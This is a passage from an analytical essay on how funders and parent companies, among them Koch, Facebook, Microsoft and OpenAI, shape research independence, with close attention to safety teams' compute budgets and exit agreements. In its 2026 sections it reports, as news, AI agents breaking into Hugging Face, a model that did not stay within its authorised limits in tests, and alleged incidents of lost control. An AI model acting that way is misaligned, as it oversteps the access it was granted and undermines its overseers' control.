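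Other donors to the programme also had to accept the agreement's terms. Additional donors normally make an institution less dependent on any one of them, but here their money would come with Koch's conditions. The agreement did allow the university to raise more for the programme than the planned budget.

The foundation's right to withdraw became narrower in one respect. If it withdrew to protect the programme's purposes, it had to keep paying for posts that it had approved in writing and that the university had already committed itself to. UnKoch My Campus omits this exception when it quotes the clause. But the clause has no such exception for withdrawals to protect the foundation's own charitable purposes. A foundation that disliked a professor's conclusions could probably have used either ground.

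The agreement left the amounts and dates of each year's payments to separate contracts. By April 2014 the university had received $1 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Any funding after the project period was at Koch's "sole discretion", and the university agreed to pay for the professorships itself from then on. This made a renewal more valuable, because without one the university would have to find money for the salaries elsewhere.

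The new terms did not satisfy critics. Jerry Funt, a student, said in KUNC's *Koch Foundation Criticized Again for Influencing Florida State* (2014) that they gave the Kochs at least as much power over hiring as before. Florida State University replied that only the faculty and the dean decided whom to hire, and that they hired only if they were willing and able to pay for the post with university money. The Faculty Senate's steering committee agreed that the revised terms did not interfere with academic freedom. Mark Isaac, the department's new chair, added that stopping his colleagues from applying to a foundation because others disliked it would itself violate their academic freedom.

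For professorships, the university's argument is the stronger one if it followed the procedure it described. A department that has already found the salary elsewhere loses little when a donor refuses, which corresponds to a large A in the publication condition. The university's reply does not address the teaching specialist, whose funding still depended on a yearly judgment by a board on which Koch had a veto.

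The foundation's later practice separates the two kinds of influence more clearly. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Grant Agreement* (2021), a template with explanatory notes, opens with a commitment to academic freedom and leaves appointments to each university's normal procedures. It also divides the money into five payments. The first comes after the agreement is signed, and the university must request each of the others by 1 June for payment around 1 August. The amounts are maximums, and the foundation owes nothing if it turns down a request. The foundation can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice if the programme is not advancing its stated mission, and recover any unspent money.

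The notes give two reasons for paying annually. Professors can change their plans as their work develops, and the donor can reconsider if the university substantially alters the project. Ryan Stowers, a programme director at the foundation, had similarly told Inside Higher Ed in 2011 that shorter gifts give both sides flexibility and reduce the risk that a university will drift from what the donor intended. Only the second reason requires a right to refuse payment, since a foundation could let professors move money between years without reserving the power to stop it. By 2021, the foundation's standard terms no longer gave it a part in choosing professors, but they still let it decide each year whether to pay, a power that attracts far less attention than a veto over a named candidate.

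### Facebook's gift to Munich

In 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The gift raised an obvious worry about independence, because the institute would study the conduct of companies like Facebook. Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist who was to lead it, told Times Higher Education that written statements left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. The university's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* describes the money as support "without further specifications".

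Both assurances concern what the institute may do with money it has received, and neither rules out Facebook stopping its payments. If the $7.5 million were paid in five equal annual payments of $1.5 million, $6 million would remain unpaid after the first. Neither the university's announcement nor Facebook's gives the dates of the payments or the grounds on which Facebook could withhold one. Facebook called the grant "initial", which suggested that more might follow.

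Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what the contract contained. In its answer, published in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), the government put the gift at €6.5 million and ruled out any influence by Facebook on the institute's priorities, research or teaching. It also disclosed that the science ministry did not have the text of the contract. The ministry relied on what the university had told it and on the university's codes of conduct for research and fundraising. The ministry may have been right, but its answer adds very little to what the university had said.

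Facebook's control over appointments is also uncertain. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela's announcement for Facebook, named Lütge as the institute's leader from the beginning. According to press reports, the university would need Facebook's approval to appoint a new director. If the reports were right, Facebook had a say in who set the institute's agenda, which is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance. This power would have mattered only if Lütge left, and he already held a chair at the university that did not depend on the gift. But the university would then have needed a successor whom Facebook would accept, and a scholar known for attacking the company would have been a risky choice.

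The announcement also offered Facebook's "industry perspective" on research proposals, to make them more useful in practice. Lütge said that researchers would share their views with Facebook as they would with others, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Such advice can improve a proposal, for instance when the sponsor knows that a planned measurement is impossible on a real system. Researchers also learn from it which projects the sponsor would like to see.

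Lütge argued that the institute would feel little pressure to please Facebook, because it would spend the money on doctoral and postdoctoral researchers with temporary contracts rather than on permanent professors. When the money ended, the university would have no salaries left to cover. This argument is reasonable as far as the university is concerned. In Florida, by contrast, losing the donor would have left permanent posts to pay for. But temporary researchers who hope for another contract at the institute have a personal interest in a renewal. The institute's search for other backers was a better protection, provided that it found some before the five years were over.

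### Longer grants and tolerance of failure

The Florida and Munich agreements show what power a payment schedule can give a funder, but not what happens to research when the funder is more patient. The best-known evidence on that comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction freely and tolerates early failure at their first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically pays for a project specified in advance over three to five years, and its reviewers are less forgiving when a scientist applies for renewal with few results.

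The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Ordinary NIH grant holders would have been an unfair comparison because HHMI picks people who are already doing exceptionally well. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records looked most like those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

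HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that did worse than their own earlier work, and they moved further into new topics. If they were simply better scientists, they should have had fewer failures, so the increase in both successes and failures is closer to what we would expect from scientists who felt free to take risks.

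Matching can only account for what the researchers could measure, such as past papers, citations and grants. HHMI's selection committees also read proposals and talked to people in the field, so they may have spotted scientists who were about to do something remarkable and would have pulled ahead under any funder. An HHMI appointment also brings more money, as well as prestige that may attract better students and more citations for the same work. The study cannot fully separate these advantages from the effect of patient funding. Its subjects were also among the most successful young biologists in the United States, and patient funding might do less for an average laboratory.

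HHMI appointments also come with freedom over topics, a gentler first review and useful feedback, so the 96% in this comparison can't be credited to the length of the appointment alone. HHMI still reviews its scientists and can decline to renew them, usually with a period of reduced funding so that they can find other support. In the terms of the invented institute, HHMI keeps the renewal decision but lowers p by making scientists much less likely to lose the next appointment because of an early disappointment.

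The failures in this study were scientific, such as an experiment that led nowhere. HHMI and the NIH had little reason to care which way a result came out, whereas a drug company or Facebook might care. The study is therefore good evidence that fear of losing a renewal discourages risky research, but only indirect evidence that it discourages unwelcome findings, because a funder that tolerates failed experiments might still drop a scientist whose findings embarrassed it.

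## Safety teams paid by their parent company

Florida State University at least had a written agreement that stated what the Koch foundation had promised and when it could stop paying. A safety team inside an AI company normally has no such agreement, because a company cannot make a contract with part of itself. The company's managers can therefore break a promise of staff or chips.

### What the parent company controls

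A parent company sets its safety team's pay, staffing and compute, as a demanding funder might. It also owns the models the team studies, so it decides which ones the researchers may examine and when. It can require them to get approval before publishing. It can also dissolve the team, move the researchers to other work and keep their code and data. An institute that loses its main funder can look for money elsewhere while its reserves last, but a dissolved team cannot.

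The replacement funding A in the publication condition is therefore close to zero for the team as a whole. Individual members have much better alternatives, because other developers and non-profits compete to hire them. A company that wants to keep them has to offer them something, and a public promise of resources is easy to make.

### OpenAI's pledge of compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

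Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped talking about endowing a prize for such research in spring 2023 and argued for an in-house team instead. Their investigation, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. An endowment would have taken the money out of the company's control, whereas managers could reconsider an in-house team's compute at any time.

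Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's safety team told Fortune that it received far less than the 20% of the company's computing power it had been promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

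The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

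### Three ways to calculate 20%

One source told Kahn that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table shows how many chips the team could have used under each interpretation if OpenAI had secured 10,000 by July 2023. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

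| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% each year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2% each year, then the rest | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

In the top row, OpenAI reserves a fifth of the chips for the team for the whole period. In the other two rows, the team gets a fifth of what the chips can do in a single year, spread over four years. OpenAI's sentence is consistent with all three interpretations, but the team would get ten times as much compute in its first year under the most generous one as under the least generous.

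Postponing the compute also makes the promise much easier to keep. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, it would have 80,000 chips in the fourth year, and the last allocation of 1,400 would be less than 2% of them. The company could then keep its promise with little sacrifice, provided that the team still existed to use the chips, but Superalignment lasted about ten months.

There was a reasonable case for giving the team less compute at the beginning. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and only then to run it on vast amounts of compute. A new team with few experiments ready would have wasted thousands of chips. But this doesn't explain why managers kept refusing compute for experiments that the researchers were ready to run.

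Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

The 1% to 2% is a share of all OpenAI's compute, while the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If capacity had since doubled, the team would have had 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount. That would break the pledge under the first two interpretations in the table and keep it under the last, so the percentage alone is not enough to determine whether OpenAI broke it.

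According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the compute commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, she could have said so. Leike also called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, OpenAI got much of the benefit of its promise before delivering the compute.

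### The shortage and the board dispute

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute grew worse after this. The team had lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share.

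One source disagreed, saying that the shortages had plagued the team from the start. The sources could all be partly right, because a shortage of chips in August could have worsened by December. If the shortage began only after the dispute, managers may have been punishing Sutskever, or may have stopped listening to a team without an advocate. If it existed from the start, the company probably never budgeted for the pledge.

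*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its compute among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes its AI models more powerful. Among the fixed-share rules the paper tests, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. This is a reason to doubt one defence OpenAI could give for quarterly budgets, that nobody can know years ahead how much compute safety research will need.

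The model also supports giving safety research its compute early, because what researchers learn can make every later AI model less dangerous. In one calculation, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Still, the result supports the opposite of the schedule in the table's last row.

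### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In the summer of 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honour its pledge to give 20% of its compute to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so he did not have to give one.

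The letter added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. Altman wrote the same in a post that NDTV reproduced. The 2023 announcement partly supports this claim: although it called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", it said the company expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to the company's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

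The 2024 version of OpenAI's promise covers "safety efforts", a much wider category than the original version's research on controlling far more capable systems. Suppose OpenAI used 15% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to filter harmful requests to ChatGPT, and another 5% for that research. It would meet the 2024 version in full and a quarter of the original, and most of the compute would go to work that a company selling a chatbot needs to do anyway.

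The four years end in July 2027, so under the interpretation most favourable to OpenAI, it could still deliver most of the compute on time. That possibility has not helped the researchers who were waiting for the compute in 2023.

### Equity that the company could take back

OpenAI still had a hold over its researchers after they resigned. It paid staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became theirs, once they had worked there long enough. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so people could leave with vested equity worth millions of dollars and wait years for a chance to sell it.

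In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

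The equity worked as a delayed payment to each person. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel it if she publicly described the compute shortage. In the publication condition, R is $2 million and A is zero, since no new employer is likely to replace the loss. Her expected loss is $100,000, so speaking out must be worth more than that to her. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so she may well keep quiet even if she has already found another job with the same salary.

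Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published an April 2023 document, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for the equity and gave OpenAI wide powers over it. Other senior executives had also signed such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause. Whether he knew makes little difference to the effect on staff, who had to judge the risk by the text in front of them.

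Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most people who had already accepted it. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, in its reply to the senators, kept an exception where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

The senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from the events at which staff can sell their equity. The company repeated in reply that it would not cancel anyone's equity. But a former employee who cannot sell her shares still gets no money from them, so the company's answer left in place some of the pressure not to criticize it.

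The exit terms also make the compute dispute harder to resolve. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, so outsiders cannot check how close each source was to the budget decisions. The source who disagreed about November 2023 also cannot easily debate the others.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had since spent years negotiating for more independence, and had considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups. They argued that a single company should not control an AI powerful enough to transform society. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing.

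DeepMind was in a weak position to insist on more autonomy from Google. It lost nearly £500 million in 2019, most of its income came from other companies in Google's group, and that year the group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. If the founders had left, they could have taken many of their colleagues with them, but they would have needed to find chips and the money to run them elsewhere.

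The new legal structure DeepMind sought could have given its own board the final say over how people used its technology, but the laboratory would still have depended on Google for computers, and Google could have raised the price. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

### Google's Ethical AI team

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI team, were working on a paper with others, including researchers at the University of Washington. It discussed the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, such as their energy use and the biases they pick up from text on the internet. Google was building such models for its own products. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

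Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had arrived for internal review one day before its deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she would remove her name if Google told her who had raised the objections and met her other conditions, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

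An employer has ordinary reasons to review papers, such as catching mistakes or protecting trade secrets, and Dean's criticisms may have been sincere. But reviewers normally ask authors to add missing references. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a further review of papers on "sensitive topics", and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. This makes it more likely that Google objected partly to the paper's conclusions.

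The paper still appeared in March 2021, because some of its authors did not work for Google and Gebru no longer did. Google's control of pay and jobs affected the team more than the research. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company, so within three months the team had lost both its leaders.

Confidentiality was also at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which draws on the Associated Press, the company said an internal review had found breaches of its rules on confidential information. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into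 the software company Hugging Face in July. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody had told him the details of what he had done wrong.

The three researchers say they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety or speaking openly. Only the company has the review, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Other safety staff have to guess as well, and those who would rather not risk their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

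### Compute shares and reorganised teams in 2026

Outsiders know of the 1% to 2% figure for Superalignment's share of compute only because people who knew the team talked to reporters. In September 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, published its own estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

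That figure is a share of research compute, not of all the company's compute. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers, the share of the total would be 3%. A single week may also be unusual, since one large experiment could change the figure considerably. Anthropic made the estimate itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Publishing them regularly might help protect safety budgets.

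OpenAI's most recent figure is for a system it introduced after the attack on Hugging Face to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the work needs 100 chips, monitoring needs another 20, or about 17% of the total. OpenAI said it would not pass this large expense on to customers. But the extra chips go to supervising today's models, so they aren't available to researchers who want to study a different question.

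In July 2026, OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the two accounts are closer than they seem. In both, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, so one person still oversees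 the work. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement is still a team, but that matters less to researchers than whether it has its own budget.

### The case for integrated teams

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can ask for changes during training, while a separate team that sees the model two weeks before its release can do little more than write a report.

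Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had made a similar argument when it dissolved Superalignment. They told The Information in May 2024 that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set the two groups against each other. Superalignment's experience gives them some support, since the team lost the competition for chips despite having a name, a public mission and the chief scientist as a leader. A team whose work improved the next product would probably have done better.

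But it would also have been doing different research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. Both kinds of work are useful, but a researcher who moves from theoretical work to testing to get more compute loses some choice over what to study. Integration also did not protect Gebru, whose team already belonged to Google's main research organisation.

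The best evidence that integrated safety staff can influence a company comes from OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026. In August it said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. Such delays are expensive, and a company that cared only about growth would have tried to avoid them.

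It is harder to say how much the new structure contributed. The attack on Hugging Face came within days of the July merger, too soon to blame the merger. The August pause followed a breach the whole industry knew about, so OpenAI might have stopped training no matter what its safety staff advised. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence because OpenAI's own tests found the problem, although politicians and the press were watching the company closely by then.

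California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its AI, and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if they are true, the failure would be one of autonomy only if managers overruled warnings from OpenAI's integrated safety staff, who may instead have missed the dangers.

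Such warnings are harder to trace when one person heads both research and safety. If the two have separate heads, a dispute over chips or a launch date has to go to someone above them both, who will at least hear both sides. As head of both, Glaese can settle many of these disputes herself. She may decide faster and know more about the model than her superiors, but fewer people will learn that anyone objected.

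## Research organisations that depend on a compute supplier

The Superalignment team had to ask OpenAI's managers for chips. OpenAI itself was in a similar position for years, because it ran its models on Microsoft's computers and needed Microsoft's consent to rent large numbers of chips elsewhere.

### What compute credits are worth

Compute credits are tied to one supplier, cannot pay salaries, and often expire. Suppose an institute plans to spend $300,000 of its own money on a supplier's computers next year, and then receives $1 million in credits from that supplier that expire after twelve months. The first $300,000 of credits frees the same amount of cash for salaries. The other $700,000 can only buy more computing. If the institute has only enough researchers to use $500,000 of it, the remaining $200,000 will expire, although the same sum in cash would have paid for another engineer.

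Compute credits can also change what the institute studies. An experiment that needs thousands of hours on a chip seems free because the credits cover it, while interviews with people who use AI systems still have to be paid for in cash.

Compute credits usually cost the supplier less than their face value, especially if its chips would otherwise stand idle, and the supplier may want something other than money in return. In 2016 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, received $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million, according to an internal Microsoft slide deck. GeekWire described the deck in a 2026 report on more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. In one email, Sam Altman complained to Musk that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, "especially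 on marketing commits". He had instead negotiated a donation of $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft, which hoped OpenAI would bring a "halo effect" to Azure, its cloud computing service.

In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for much more computing power to train AI systems to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's managers found the cost too high, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for AI. OpenAI was in a strong position because it could easily replace Microsoft.

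### The costs of changing supplier

Replacing a supplier becomes harder as a research group builds its work around one company's machines. The table gives invented figures for an institute that wants to leave its supplier after using half of its $1 million in credits.

| Cost of moving | Why it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost credits | Another supplier will not accept them | $500,000 |
| Repeated experiments | Researchers must check that old and new results are comparable | $120,000 |
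| Rewritten code | Programs tuned for one kind of chip may run slowly or not at all on another | $90,000 |
| Double running | The institute pays both suppliers during the move | $50,000 |
| Copied data | The old supplier may charge for sending data out | $40,000 |
| Total | | $800,000 |

These costs expose the institute to the hold-up problem. Most of the total is credits it would lose, so the supplier has less leverage as the institute spends them. But by the time they run out, the institute may want another donation.

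The table also leaves out how quickly work can stop and how long it can take to replace a supplier. The institute's code and data sit on the supplier's machines, and if the supplier suspends the account, work stops the same day, whereas a late grant payment stops work only when the reserves run out. During a chip shortage, another supplier may have none to rent for months. The institute can protect its data by keeping a copy elsewhere, but it can do little with the copy until it has chips to analyse it.

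### Microsoft becomes OpenAI's main funder

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology. The Information reported that the deal included a lot of Azure credits, so OpenAI could train its models practically for free. Microsoft also gained a veto over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

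The prospect of more money from Microsoft affected OpenAI's priorities before Microsoft had promised it. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted this before they would invest as much as $10 billion more, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation. According to documents seen by Fortune, its revenue for the year was less than $30 million, far below the target. Microsoft still invested the $10 billion in January 2023, after ChatGPT's success. A funder's target can therefore redirect an organisation's work even if the funder doesn't enforce it. But OpenAI also needed revenue for its own reasons, so Microsoft's influence doesn't fully explain its shift towards commercial work.

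### The November 2023 dispute

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. None of its members could hold a financial interest in the business, so that the board could put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

A day later, Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported for Semafor that Microsoft was paying in tranches and that a significant portion of the investment was cloud computing instead of cash. His sources were unnamed, and both companies declined to comment. If the sources were right, Microsoft still held most of the promised money ten months after the investment.

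*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could have threatened to suspend the next instalment of its investment and cut off OpenAI's computing power unless the board reinstated Altman. OpenAI might have been able to sue, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before the case reached a judge. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was spending heavily on staff and chips. It could not easily switch suppliers, because chips were scarce worldwide and tens of millions of customers were using its models.

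Kahn was describing what Microsoft could do. The messages that GeekWire quotes show Nadella preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, and none of them contains such a threat. Over the weekend Microsoft's lawyers drew up a new subsidiary for Altman, and on Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire him and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and the equity they had yet to receive would cost about $25 billion.

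### Microsoft's leverage and the staff revolt

The board might have lost even if Microsoft had paid the full $10 billion in cash in January instead of in stages. The board would have had plenty of money, but employees would still have threatened to resign out of loyalty to Altman. They also had a financial reason to want him back, because investors were negotiating to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and were threatening to withdraw.

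If the staff had stayed, the board could have continued under a new chief executive for as long as Microsoft kept supplying compute. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that weekend that Microsoft remained fully committed to the partnership. The threat of mass resignation was therefore probably the most immediate reason the board gave way. Microsoft's wealth and compute made that threat much more credible, because researchers who left OpenAI could expect chips and equivalent pay at Microsoft.

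Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also strengthened its position. According to Albergotti, Microsoft could have kept running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the partnership had broken down. This reduced the power the board would normally have had, since Microsoft had built the models into Windows, Office and the programming service GitHub, and needed them as much as OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers. Microsoft would have lost access to future models, but that mattered less in a dispute that lasted days.

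Microsoft also influenced who would oversee OpenAI next. Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors, and they objected to several. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Nadella said he had opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, GeekWire reported. But Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became a director even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future. Still, while OpenAI was waiting for money from Microsoft, its main funder, it would have struggled to appoint anyone Microsoft firmly rejected.

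### OpenAI finds other suppliers

The dispute also cost OpenAI money after Altman returned. He had asked Nadella for billions more that autumn, and Nadella had seemed open to this but changed his mind after the dismissal. The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster* (2024) relays this from the New York Times, which spoke to 19 people involved. Microsoft kept refusing, and OpenAI began to look elsewhere. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sign a $10 billion computing deal with Oracle.

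Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with a first option on new business, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. It gave up that option in October 2025. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models until 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon.

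In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their ties again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud supplier, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft could have reached $135 billion through 2030, and that the new terms would save OpenAI $97 billion. The difference of $38 billion matches the cap that GeekWire mentions.

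OpenAI is much less exposed to a sudden decision by Microsoft than it was in 2023. But its contracts with Microsoft and Amazon total $288 billion, more than 14 times its 2025 revenue of roughly $20 billion. A research manager who wants chips for work that will never make money has less reason to worry about one supplier's opinion, but must compete for those chips with products whose revenue has to cover the contracts.

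### SoftBank's condition

The October 2025 agreement also determined how much OpenAI would receive from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. In March 2025 SoftBank had promised up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. The size of the second payment depended on OpenAI reorganising its for-profit business, which until then had limited investors' returns. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would pay up to $30 billion if OpenAI finished by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise.

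Missing the deadline would therefore have cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion, so GeekWire's statement that the funding could not proceed without the restructuring is too strong. Fortune (2025) reported a smaller cut, from $30 billion to $20 billion, because it counted only SoftBank's own contribution and excluded the $10 billion that SoftBank planned to pass to other investors.

SoftBank's deadline increased Microsoft's bargaining power, because Microsoft could block the restructuring with its 2019 veto. Both sides knew that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would lose $20 billion unless it found other investors. This is the hold-up problem with a third party's money at stake. Microsoft got a 27% stake and the $250 billion purchase commitment, but it did not dictate all the terms, since it gave up its first option to supply OpenAI's computing. It is unclear how much the deadline affected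 the outcome.

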